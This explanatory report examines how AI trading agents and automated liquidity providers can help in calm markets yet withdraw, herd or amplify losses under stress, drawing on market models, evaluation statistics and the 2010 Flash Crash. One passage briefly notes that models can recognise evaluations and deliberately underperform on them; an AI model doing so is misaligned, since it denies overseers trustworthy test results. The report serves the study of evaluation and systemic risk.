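# AI systems that help in calm conditions but amplify harm under stress

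## What it means to help in calm and harm under stress

A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. For example, a firm might offer to buy a share at $99.95 and to sell it at $100.05. On an ordinary day, buyers and sellers arrive in roughly equal numbers, so the firm earns ten cents on each share it buys and resells, and its customers can trade at once instead of waiting for someone who wants the opposite. On a day when nearly everyone needs to sell, each purchase leaves the firm holding more shares that are losing value, so it withdraws its offers and the sellers lose their buyer.

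Many kinds of automated systems can improve outcomes in ordinary conditions and worsen them in a crisis. This concern now extends to AI, including LLM agents, which are large language models set up to take actions, such as placing orders, as well as answer questions. Financial markets offer the best-documented precedent, since they have relied on automated trading for decades and keep detailed records of their bad days. Such systems are hard to evaluate because evaluators have to judge them before a crisis, mostly on evidence from ordinary days.

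### Liquidity, regime shift and distribution shift

A market maker supplies liquidity, which is how easily something can be traded quickly without moving its price much. NYSE's *Market Makers in Financial Markets* repeats the US Securities and Exchange Commission's definition, under which such a firm "stands ready" to trade a stock with others at prices it has made public. The definition doesn't specify how long the firm stands ready or under what market conditions. Many market makers can stop offering prices whenever they like, but a designated market maker has accepted a duty to keep offering them, usually in return for privileges or payment.

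A regime shift is a change in the conditions a system works under that makes past data a poor guide to what follows. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it meets in use. A regime shift usually brings a distribution shift, but a distribution shift can occur without a regime shift. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of beta testers, whose tasks may differ from those of the general public. That difference exists from the first day, and a developer can measure it. A market panic, by contrast, may begin a year after testing ends and resemble nothing in the test data.

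Stress here means the surrounding conditions as well as the shock itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on financial stability, Danielsson (2026) argues that the state of a system matters more than the size of the shock that hits it. A cyberattack on a bank is a costly nuisance on a calm day, but the same attack on 16 March 2020, when the Covid pandemic had set off a rush for cash, would have deepened a crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes shocks, which are hard to predict, from vulnerabilities, which are features of a financial system that would make stress worse and that supervisors can monitor as they build up. An AI system's tendency to fail under stress is a vulnerability in this sense, already present on calm days but not visible in that day's results.

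### Withdrawal, herding and amplification

Withdrawal means that a system stops or sharply reduces its service when conditions worsen, as some trading firms did in the Flash Crash of May 2010. Anand and Venkataraman, in *Should Exchanges impose Market Maker obligations?*, studied voluntary liquidity providers on the Toronto Stock Exchange and found them active in periods of high volatility. They were concerned about periods of high inventory risk, such as one-sided order flow, when a market maker risks getting stuck with what it has bought. Another version of the study, *Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making* (2012), reports that market makers "scale back in unison" when conditions turn unfavorable, but participate more and earn higher profits when volatility is higher. An evaluator who measured stress by volatility would therefore have rated these firms as dependable.

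Herding means that many systems take the same action at the same time, whether by copying or because they share models, data or signals. In August 2007, a number of quantitative funds running the same strategies sold out of them together, which Danielsson lists among the precedents for AI-driven crises. Cutting risk may have been sensible for each fund, but the damage came from so many doing it at once, so a test of one fund's program would have missed it. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. I* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simulated market, where one side of the list of standing orders empties only when a large fraction of the traders imitate one another strongly. Testing strategies individually can even be misleading. In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), strategies that follow the herd have the shortest stress episodes of their own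 but lengthen the stress of the market as a whole.

Amplification means that a system's response to a disturbance makes the disturbance larger or longer. The classic case is portfolio insurance, which contributed to the crash of 19 October 1987. To cap clients' losses, its programs sold stock-index futures as prices fell. The selling pushed prices down further, which triggered more selling. One large seller is enough to start this loop, which the Federal Reserve also describes among institutions that must sell assets quickly to repay their investors. Their forced sales cause further price declines and spread stress to other firms.

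In a real crisis the failures usually occur together, as when the Toronto market makers withdrew as a herd. But *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026) simulates a case of withdrawal without amplification. A market maker active in two markets pulled back from the calm one because the other was under stress. The quantity it offered to trade in the calm market fell by 64%, and the gap between its quotes and the middle price widened by 136%. That market stayed calm because its other traders were anchored to an estimate of what the asset was worth and absorbed the difference. The result comes from a model and depends on that anchor, so it shows only that such a case is possible.

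The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and a remedy for one failure can worsen another. Dealing with withdrawal requires giving providers a reason or a duty to stay, or having a substitute ready. Adding providers will not fix herding if they all run the same model. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) argues for preserving diversity in how traders represent and process information, on the ground that similar AI traders share blind spots "that remain latent until stress exposes them". Amplification requires weakening the feedback loop with limits on position size, slower selling or a pause in trading. A duty to keep operating might prevent withdrawal, but it would also keep an amplifying program running when someone should switch it off. Pausing trading, which might break a spiral, also interrupts service.

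### Why averages hide the problem

In an invented example, a system gives its users 1 unit of benefit on each calm day and does them 150 units of harm on each stress day, and one day in 100 is a stress day. Its true average is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51 units a day, so its users would be better off without it. An evaluator watches it for 100 days. If the days are independent, the chance of seeing no stress day is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and in that case the evaluator records an average of +1.

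| Stress days seen in 100 | Chance | Average the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +1.00 |
| 1 | 37% | −0.51 |
| 2 | 18% | −2.02 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −3.53 or worse |

The average over many evaluators is correct, but each evaluator has only one record, and more than a third of these records contain no stress days. Every day in such a record shows the same gain, so nothing in it suggests that the evaluator was lucky. A longer trial helps, but slowly. After 250 days, about a year of trading, the chance of having seen no stress days is still 8%, and it takes 299 days to bring it below 5%.

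Crises that are rarer and more severe make the evaluator's job harder. If the stress day comes once in 1,000 days and causes 1,500 units of harm, the true average barely moves, to −0.50, but the chance of a 250-day record with no harm rises to 78%.

A system that merely switches itself off under stress still causes a loss that day when people have come to depend on it. If a cheap automated service has driven out slower alternatives during the calm months, its users face the crisis with less than they had before it arrived, and the loss includes what those alternatives would have provided.

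### What a clean record can prove

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to doctors reading reports of operations with no complications. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied it to AI safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, its harm rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence.

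Under the rule, the evaluator's 100 spotless days are consistent with a stress-day rate of up to 3%, three times the true one. The invented system breaks even when one day in 151 is a stress day, so the evaluator would need a clean run of about 450 days to conclude that it does more good than harm. A system with the true rate of 1% would produce such a run only about once in 100 attempts, so the rule would rarely lead to the wrong conclusion in this case.

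It works, however, only because the example draws calm and stress days at random from the same mixture the system will meet in use. Kaur states this limit formally, with Q as the distribution of test conditions and P as the distribution in use. A clean result on draws from Q bounds the failure rate under Q. Without an assumption linking the two distributions, it places no bound on the rate under P, because all the failures may occur in conditions that are very rare under Q but common under P. A thousand tests in calm conditions therefore support a confident statement only about calm conditions, since a system that fails on every stress day would produce the same results as one that never fails.

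The remedy is to count calm days and stress days separately. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies within subgroups, such as an age group, where n is the number of patients in the subgroup. It applies to conditions in the same way. Suppose a record covers 1,000 days without a failure, and ten of them were stress days. The bound over all days is 0.3%. For stress days alone, n is ten, and an exact calculation gives a bound of 26%. If the record has no stress days, the evaluator has learned nothing about them, and the bound is 100%.

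The days must also be independent of one another, but calm days tend to come in long runs. Kaur shows that correlation between trials reduces the effective sample size. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, the nominal count must be divided by 1.9. As a rough guide, 100 such days carry as much information as about 53 independent days.

More refined methods still depend on what the tests sampled. Li and colleagues devised a procedure for deciding when to stop testing, based on an upper bound on the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, the bound took an average of 3,045 sessions to fall below 10%. The procedure assumes a fixed distribution of tasks in deployment. Testers may draw tasks from a different distribution only if they know the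 ratio between the two and that ratio has an upper limit. It has no upper limit for a condition that the tests never include. Li and colleagues write that knowing when to stop would be "hopeless" if a failure rate could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because past trials would carry no information about future ones.

An evaluator can still use knowledge from outside the sample. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from everything already known about an event that is possible but absent from the data. For example, anyone who has read some financial history knows that panics happen, even if there were none in the last 100 days.

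### Wrong-way risk

Bankers call it wrong-way risk when the amount a borrower owes them tends to grow just as the borrower becomes less able to pay. Danielsson applies the term to AI in finance. When a system performs well in normal times, people trust it more, give it larger tasks and supervise it less. But its training data contain very little about extreme events, and almost nothing about how other firms and the authorities will react during one, so the system is least reliable when the stakes are highest.

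Suppose the owner of the invented system doubles its size after every 100 days without a loss. Each doubling also doubles the gain on a calm day and the loss on the first stress day, so that loss rises from 150 units to 300 and then to 600. About one owner in seven would double the system twice before seeing a stress day. Those owners would have more to lose than at the start, despite a longer and better record.

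Danielsson argues this without measuring it, and the slides do not claim that AI must fail in a crisis. When a shock is moderate, a system that protects its owner's interests will often do best by absorbing it, or even trading against it, which steadies the market. When its owner must get out to survive, the system does best by getting out before everyone else. Its effect on the market can therefore reverse as shocks become more severe, and its record in calm conditions shows only the steadying effect. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a game-theoretic model, in which AI makes crises faster and more severe through its speed, its reliance on common data and each firm's incentive to do what the others are doing.

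A system can help in calm conditions and harm under stress without any intent to deceive. This differs from another problem that worries AI safety researchers, in which models behave well because they detect a test. Kaur notes that models can also deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognize. Danielsson describes financial institutions as maximizing profit subject to not going bankrupt. On perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, the bankruptcy constraint has no effect and they pursue profit; on the remaining day, they care most about survival. Their objective is the same throughout. An evaluator could read a market maker's entire program, find the line that stops quoting once the firm holds too many shares, and confirm that the program followed its instructions on every day of the record, but the firm never held enough shares on those days to trigger that line.

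## How stabilizing agents become destabilizing in theory

Feedback traders respond to the last price move. Positive feedback traders buy after a rise and sell after a fall, which tends to prolong a disturbance, while negative feedback traders do the opposite, which tends to shorten it. Irene Aldridge's *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* models markets with each kind of trader mathematically and proves that the usual risk measures cannot distinguish between the two markets.

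### Two markets with the same volatility

Traders in Aldridge's model buy from and sell to a pool of two assets, at a price that a formula updates after every round of orders. The return in period t is

rₜ = β × sign(rₜ₋₁) + newsₜ

where the sign is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. β is the net push that feedback traders give the price. It is positive when herd-followers outweigh the traders who lean against moves, and negative when the leaners outweigh the herd. The news is random, equally likely to be good or bad, and has a typical size of s.

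If β and s are both 1%, the herd pushes the price up by 1% after a rise and down by 1% after a fall. About half of all periods follow a rise and half follow a fall, so half the returns scatter around +1% and half around −1%. If an equal number of traders who lean replace the herd, they push the price down by 1% after a rise and up by 1% after a fall, so half the returns still scatter around +1% and half around −1%. Both markets produce the same collection of returns in a different order.

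Volatility doesn't depend on the order of returns, so it is 1.4% in both markets. Neither does value-at-risk, the loss exceeded in only a small share of periods, such as 1%. Turnover is also the same, because both markets have the same number of traders placing one order each per period. A regulator who capped any of these measures would treat the two markets identically.

The two markets differ in how long stress lasts. If every fall counts as stress, a stress episode is a run of consecutive falls. With herding, a fall follows a fall unless good news exceeds 1%, so the probability of another fall is 84% and the average run lasts 1/(1 − 0.84), or 6.3 periods. With leaning, a fall follows a fall only if bad news exceeds 1%, which has a probability of 16%, so the average run lasts 1.19 periods. Each market has about 500 falls in 1,000 periods, but they occur in about 80 runs with herding and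 about 420 with leaning. If β is twice s, the average run lasts 44 periods with herding and 1.02 with leaning.

These figures depend on counting even the smallest falls as stress. In one of Aldridge's simulations, with β at 0.8 times s, only falls larger than s counted. Episodes then lasted an average of 1.72 periods in one market and 1.04 in the other. The difference between the markets is therefore much smaller for severe falls, unless the feedback is very strong.

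### A test that uses the order of returns

The simplest way to tell the markets apart is to count how often two consecutive returns have the same sign. Without feedback, this happens half the time. Herding raises that share and leaning lowers it, so the test classifies a market as herding if the share is above 50%.

The test needs a longer record when the feedback is weaker relative to the news. If β is no larger than s, 9 × (s/β)² × ln(1/δ) returns are always enough for an error probability of δ, and any test needs at least ½ × (s/β)² × ln(1/4δ). With β/s = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, about 2,700 returns are sufficient and about 80 are necessary. Both bounds are loose, and by a normal approximation the test needs about 425 returns, or 20 months of daily trading data.

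Strong feedback can be detected much sooner. When β equals s, 27 returns are enough. Feedback that is hard to detect also does less damage, since at β/s = 0.1 the average run of falls lasts 2.2 periods with herding and 1.9 with leaning.

The test has to use the market's returns, because a herd-follower's own results are misleading. In the model, a herd-follower is fully invested, half invested or out of the market, and moves one step at a time. It sells one step after each fall, so after two falls it owns nothing and can lose nothing more. Its stress never lasts longer than two periods, whatever prices do. But its sales push the price down for everyone who still holds the asset, and a firm that audited such a program by the program's own losses would miss this harm and see prompt risk control.

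*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in trading agents trained on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The herd-following agents had the most frequent and shortest stress episodes. The evidence is thin because it comes from one training run per configuration and from charts compared by eye. The agents' trades also did not move prices, so the experiment could not show their effect on the market.

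### Why profit-seeking traders join the herd

If trading against the herd shortens stress, it matters who would choose to do it. Aldridge adds traders who care only about profit and can trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. Each position lasts one period and incurs a fee.

Leaning against the herd always loses money on average in this model, because the herd keeps pushing in the direction of the last move and the trader also pays the fee. A rider earns the herd's push times q, minus the fee, where q is the probability that the next move has the same sign as the last. A rider cannot profit from moving the price, because closing the position undoes the effect of opening it. But riders as a group make trends last longer, which raises q, so each new rider makes riding more attractive to the next.

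Whether the share of riders grows or shrinks therefore depends on how many of the profit-seekers start as riders. In a numerical example, the threshold is about 21%. When 15% began as riders and all the profit-seekers gradually moved toward whatever paid better, the share of riders fell to 0.9%. When 40% began as riders, it rose to 98%. The average run of falls lengthened from 2.62 periods with the herd alone to 3.59. A high enough fee would drive the riders out, but no fee would make leaning profitable.

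The result depends on the price having no link to what the asset is worth. Where such a link exists, a trader can buy after an excessive fall and wait for the price to recover. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* treats the link as decisive and describes a liquidity crisis as "a failure of fundamental anchoring, not of market making". The two accounts are compatible. If profit-seeking traders trust their valuations in calm conditions but lose that trust in a crisis, they could switch from leaning against price moves to riding them without changing their objective.

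### Market makers that leave together

Market makers also trade against the herd, but they earn a spread for doing so. In Aldridge's model, they take the other side of the herd's orders, hold the position for one period and then unwind it. This is profitable as long as the spread exceeds the average loss from trading against the herd. In the numerical example, market makers cut the average run of price falls from 2.62 periods to 2.00 when there are no riders.

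As riders bring in more capital, trends last longer and the market makers' losses grow. These losses reach the spread when rider capital is 0.51, on a scale where the herd's size is 0.3. If some market makers then leave, trends last even longer and the remaining market makers lose more, so they all leave. The average run of falls then jumps from 3.00 periods to 3.37.

The market makers do not return when rider capital falls back to 0.50. Without them, trends last longer than before the collapse, so the first to come back would lose money. They return only when rider capital falls below 0.21. This is hysteresis, meaning that the market's state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. At a rider capital of 0.4, an evaluator would find full participation before a collapse and none after it.

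The distance between the two thresholds, 0.30, equals the amount of herd trading that the market makers absorb at full capacity. The more they absorb in calm conditions, the further conditions must improve before they return. The jump in the example is only about 12%, so it illustrates an abrupt exit better than a disaster. The thresholds become less sharp when traders learn gradually. In a simulation, the market makers left at about 0.6 and returned at about 0.1.

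Hysteresis can also arise in a single firm. *Optimal Adaptive Market Making* (2026) derives it from the fixed costs of starting and stopping. A market maker that has paid to set up its quotes will tolerate somewhat worse conditions before withdrawing, and once out it waits for a clear improvement before returning. An evaluator could find the thresholds for leaving and returning by testing the firm's program alone, but such a test would miss the thresholds in Aldridge's model, which come from how the market makers affect one another.

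### Liquidity spirals

Those market makers leave because the work stops paying. Brunnermeier and Pedersen explain in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* that traders may also withdraw when the work pays best, because they run out of money. In their model, traders borrow to buy an asset, which serves as collateral for the loan. Lenders advance less than the full price, and traders must cover the difference, called the margin, with their own capital. Lenders set the margin high enough to cover all but roughly the worst 1% of price moves.

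The effect of a price fall depends on what lenders know. If they can tell that temporary selling has pushed the price below the asset's value, they expect a recovery and can accept a smaller margin. Traders can then buy more when buyers are scarce. If lenders see only prices, they may conclude from the fall that the asset has become riskier and demand a larger margin.

In a numerical example, an asset last traded at 130 and is now worth 120, and customers want to sell 30 units. The margin is about 30 per unit, so traders with capital of 900 can just about fund the whole purchase, and the price stays at 120. Then the traders lose 150 on unrelated business. The remaining 750 funds only about 25 units, so the price has to fall. The fall raises the margin, so the traders can fund fewer units and the price falls again. The only stable price left is far below the asset's value. Even before the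 loss, the price could also have settled at about 94, where higher margins would have kept it.

This is a margin spiral. A loss spiral occurs when traders already own the asset, so a falling price costs them capital and forces them to sell. The two spirals together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. A small loss of capital affects the price in proportion to 1/(k − l), where k reflects the margin and l is the total strength of the feedback. As an illustration with invented numbers, if k is 10 and there is no feedback, the effect is 0.10. Either spiral alone, with a strength of 4, raises the effect to 0.17. With both at once, l is 8 and the effect is 0.50.

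When traders have ample capital, small changes in that capital do not affect the price. Trading records from calm periods therefore cannot show how far the price would fall if capital ran short. A trading firm's accounts and loan contracts give some indication, because they show how large a loss or margin increase the firm could survive.

A fund that plans for higher margins may still run out of funding. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management estimated that margins on top-rated commercial mortgages could rise from 2% to 10% in severe stress, and it negotiated loans with margins fixed for several weeks. But other firms with similar strategies faced higher margins, and in the spiral that followed, the fund could not finance its positions. Fourteen banks took it over in September 1998. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) combines funding limits with weak anchoring,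 so traders short of funds withdraw their offers when prices are only loosely connected to value.

### The decision to run

A firm may also sell before anyone forces it to, because it expects others to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann model this as a game in which investors, some human and some AI, each choose to run or stay. The financial system has a resilience θ, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds θ. Running pays zero. Staying always costs c, and it brings in a benefit b only if there is no crisis.

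Each investor has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the system's resilience, θ. An investor who is exactly undecided between staying and running thinks the share of others who will run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that this share stays below θ is therefore θ, so staying earns θb − c on average, where b is the benefit and c is the cost. This is zero when θ = c/b. If the cost is half the benefit, a system suffers a crisis when its resilience is below 0.5 and survives when it is above.

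AI could give investors more accurate information, which would not move this threshold but would remove mistakes on both sides of it. Poorly informed investors sometimes run from a sound system and sometimes stay in one that is about to fail. With accurate information, nobody runs needlessly on an ordinary day, but everybody runs once resilience drops below the threshold.

Speed does move the threshold. In the model, a human who tries to run succeeds with probability p, while an AI always succeeds. If AI makes up a share μ of investors, the threshold becomes

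θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

The expression in brackets is the largest share of investors who can get out. Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The threshold is 0.30 with only humans, 0.40 when half the investors are AI, and 0.50 when all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the all-human market but fail in one where half are AI.

Shared information can make the outcome unpredictable. If public signals are accurate enough compared with private ones, investors may all stay because they expect the others to stay, or all run because they expect the others to run. An evaluator could not then predict which would happen from the system's resilience alone. Danielsson and Uthemann propose central bank lending that starts automatically once prices fall by a set amount, because investors who expect the lending have less reason to run.

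Each investor in the model decides only once, so the model can show that runs become more likely and more complete, but not how long they take. The prediction that crises will unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks rests on a separate argument about how fast AI can analyze and trade. The effect of speed on the threshold does not depend on intelligence, since any technology that helped investors withdraw more reliably would raise the threshold in the same way.

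### Similarities that stay hidden until stress

Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI systems rely on similar data and methods. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* explains how supervisors could overlook that similarity. In the paper's model, each trading program has a representation layer, which turns market data into features such as the strength of a trend, and a readout layer, which weights those features to forecast the next return.

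Two firms might use the same representation layer but train their own weights. Their forecasts would differ on ordinary days, so a supervisor comparing them would see two independent traders. But if the shared features leave out something that matters only in a crisis, such as whether dealers are short of funds, neither firm can recover it by changing its weights, and both programs would miss the same danger.

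The mathematical support for this is limited. The paper proves that the distance between two programs' forecasts is at most C₁ times the difference in their weights plus C₂ times the difference in their representations, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. This upper limit allows forecasts to converge under stress but does not imply that they will, because the term for the weights remains even when the representations are identical.

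The paper also proposes an experiment to settle the question. It would compare two groups of programs whose forecasts differ by similar amounts, one with similar representations and one with varied ones, first in a calm market and then through a series of large shocks. The paper predicts that the groups will behave alike until the shocks begin, but it reports no results. Because a measure of similarity based on past data may give too little weight to rare stress conditions, the paper suggests deliberately including extreme conditions.

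A simulation in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) produced a similar pattern. The simulated firms trained trading agents on overlapping data toward similar goals. The correlation between the agents' positions stayed roughly stable from calm to stress, but the risk of joint losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3% because a common stress signal overwhelmed the small differences between the agents. A supervisor who tracked only the correlation would have missed this increase.

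Removing the data and models that agents share may not stop them from moving together. In the model of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), agents with nothing in common still move together because the protocol through which they interact makes them more deferential under stress. An inventory of shared data and models would miss this problem. Auditing each agent individually can also miss group risks. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) finds that agents can each pass an audit and still be extremely fragile as a group when they respond to common factors.

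### When the feedback changes sign

Aldridge's detection theorem assumes that β never changes, and a regime shift could easily break that assumption. Suppose traders lean against price moves for 1,000 periods, with β = −0.5s, and then a crisis makes them herd, with β = +0.5s. Consecutive returns have the same sign 31% of the time before the switch and 69% after it. After 100 periods of herding, the share over the whole record is still only 34%, so the test still indicates leaning with high confidence. It would take about 1,000 periods of herding to reverse that result.

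A monitor designed to detect changes would do better. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that such a monitor can use a score that falls on average before a change and rises on average after it. Its average delay in detecting a change is at least ln(γ)/D, where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and D is the average evidence in each new observation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this limit to errors in the output of language models. When β switches sign in Aldridge's model, D is 2(β/s)². The table assumes one false alarm per 1,000 periods, so γ is 1,000.

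| Strength of feedback (β/s) | Average run of falls, leaning | Average run of falls, herding | Returns sufficient to identify a constant β (5% error) | Minimum average delay in noticing a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2,700 | 345 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 108 | 14 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 27 | 3.5 |

The limit is exact only when false alarms are very rare, so the smallest calculated delays are approximate. Even so, when β equals s, the best possible monitor would take more than half the length of an average run of falls to detect that the market had changed.

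Stock market records suggest that feedback varies with conditions. Sentana and Wadhwani (1992), in *Feedback Traders and Stock Return Autocorrelations*, studied a century of daily returns. When volatility was low, a rise tended to follow a rise and a fall to follow a fall, but when volatility was high, returns tended to reverse, especially after price declines. They concluded that positive feedback trading is stronger when volatility is high. By Aldridge's test, the same pattern would mean herding in calm conditions and leaning against price moves under stress, which would be reassuring.

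The disagreement comes from what each model assumes about the other traders. Chau, Deesomsak and Lau, in *Investor Sentiment and Feedback Trading*, set out the older model, in which rational investors hold whatever shares the feedback traders do not. Its expected return is

E(Rₜ) = ρ + aσ² − g × aσ² × Rₜ₋₁

where ρ is the risk-free return, a is the rational investors' aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of returns and g is the strength of the feedback. After a rise, positive feedback traders want more shares. Rational investors give them up only at a price high enough to make the next return look poor, so herding produces reversals, and more strongly when the variance is high. In Aldridge's basic model, the herd's orders move the price a period later and nobody anticipates them, so herding produces continuations. If the older model is right, the sign-agreement test would report leaning exactly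 when herding was strongest.

Infrequent trading and changes in investors' aversion to risk could also explain the historical pattern. When some shares trade infrequently, an index can appear to continue its moves. Chau and colleagues found the same link between volatility and reversals in three large US exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a single share), where infrequent trading is a less likely explanation. The discussion-paper version of *Feedback Traders and Stock Return Autocorrelations* suggests that a crisis might strengthen herding if people become more averse to risk as they lose wealth, because falling prices would then lead them to sell.

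The cryptocurrency data match neither of Aldridge's two markets. Aldridge and colleagues divided the variance of two-hour returns by twice the variance of one-hour returns. This ratio would be above one with herding and below one with leaning. It was between 1.010 and 1.017, which is not a statistically significant difference from one. That could mean there was no feedback, or that feedback of opposite signs canceled out over two years. Hours with losses above 2% clustered slightly, in episodes that averaged 1.09 to 1.13 hours, compared with 1.02 to 1.04 if the losses had been independent. Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to volatile hours following one another, which cannot happen in the model because s is constant. All three coins had their largest hourly loss in the same hour of 10 October 2025, when one fell by 32.5%, and a monitor that used hourly prices would have had only one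 observation of the fall.

When a trader follows a fixed rule, an evaluator can calculate the feedback between its trades and prices without waiting for a crisis. Leveraged exchange-traded funds offer a multiple of an asset's daily return, so they must buy after a rise and sell after a fall. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback with the market's capacity to absorb it, and finds a tipping point beyond which the model has no stable solution. For funds tied to the chipmaker SK Hynix, the measured strength was 0.58, below the tipping point but high enough for closing prices to overreact to every kind of information. For Samsung it was 0.22, below all the model's danger thresholds. This method depends on the funds' rule being public and staying the same under stress, and an AI agent that learns its strategy has no such rule to publish.

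## Trading records of what liquidity providers did in past crises

Firms keep their trading rules secret, but exchanges record every trade and the account behind it. Researchers with access to these records can work out who kept trading in a crisis, who withdrew and who sold. The most detailed study of this kind covers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in just over half an hour.

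### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the European debt crisis was already straining markets that day. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their findings of 30 September 2010 form part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official sequence of events, given here in New York time.

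| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
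| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the fall |

The company was protecting itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule is cautious on an ordinary day, because a busier market can usually absorb more sales. At the average volume of the three days before, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in roughly two hours and twenty minutes. During the crash it sold about 2,600 a minute, so volume must have been about five times as high if the program kept to its target. But panic also raises volume, and CNNMoney describes how the program sent more sell orders as volume rose. The rule that limited the program's impact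 in calm conditions therefore made it amplify the fall.

The pause lasted five seconds. The exchange's safeguard pauses trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the E-mini down by more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place until an auction sets a new opening price. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with letting traders supply the missing liquidity. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it.

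A second liquidity crisis followed in individual shares. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, about 2 billion shares worth $56 billion changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 prices. An average over all the shares traded would have hidden what happened in some shares and funds, which had no real buyers or sellers left. Trades in them went through at stub quotes of a penny or $100,000, placeholder prices far from what anyone would normally pay or accept.

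### Who bought and who sold

Kirilenko and colleagues had the trades of more than 15,000 accounts for 6 May and the three days before. They looked for intermediaries, meaning accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little. Over the three calm days, an intermediary's position at the close had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day had to stay very close to that level. They labeled the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders. The others, about 190 on a typical day, traded much less often. The E-mini market does not require any intermediary to keep trading.

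The researchers chose these groups using only data from the calm days and kept the same accounts in them for the crash. If they had used data from 6 May, a firm stuck with a large position would no longer have counted as an intermediary, and intermediaries as a group would have looked steadier than they were.

| High-frequency traders in the E-mini | Average of 3–5 May | 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 15 | 16 |
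| Share of all trading | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Contracts traded | about 820,000 | about 1,456,000 |
| Share of own trading that used up other traders' standing orders | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Limit that the group's net position stayed within | about 4,000 contracts | about 4,000 contracts |

Most of the daily figures look reassuring, but they cover 405 minutes of trading and the fall lasted 13. The high-frequency traders' share of trading fell, although the number of contracts they traded rose by 77% because total volume more than doubled. They also used up other traders' orders slightly less often. An evaluator with only these figures would not know that the buy orders had almost run out at 2:45.

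The two groups of intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined on any of the four days, while the mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000. As prices fell, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The intermediaries bought some of these, but their positions stayed within the usual range. Most of the rest went to traders who were probably selling shares at the same time to profit from the price difference, which carried the selling into the stock market.

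Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped much further. They sold about twice as many contracts as there were buy orders left when the pause began. The slower intermediaries kept what they had bought until trading resumed.

Kirilenko and colleagues also measured how each group's position changed from second to second as the price moved. For each tick (a quarter of an index point) that the price fell, the high-frequency traders normally sold about 31 contracts in the same second. This made them positive feedback traders over very short periods, even on calm days. During the crash they sold about 33 contracts per tick, which was not a significant change. That estimate is rough because it comes from only 808 seconds of falling prices, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 19 to 47.

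The slower intermediaries did change how they traded. For each tick down, they normally bought about 15 contracts in the same second, but during the crash they bought only about one. Changes in how they responded to earlier price moves roughly offset this drop, so they had not simply left the market. However, the official investigation found that fewer of them were active during parts of the crash.

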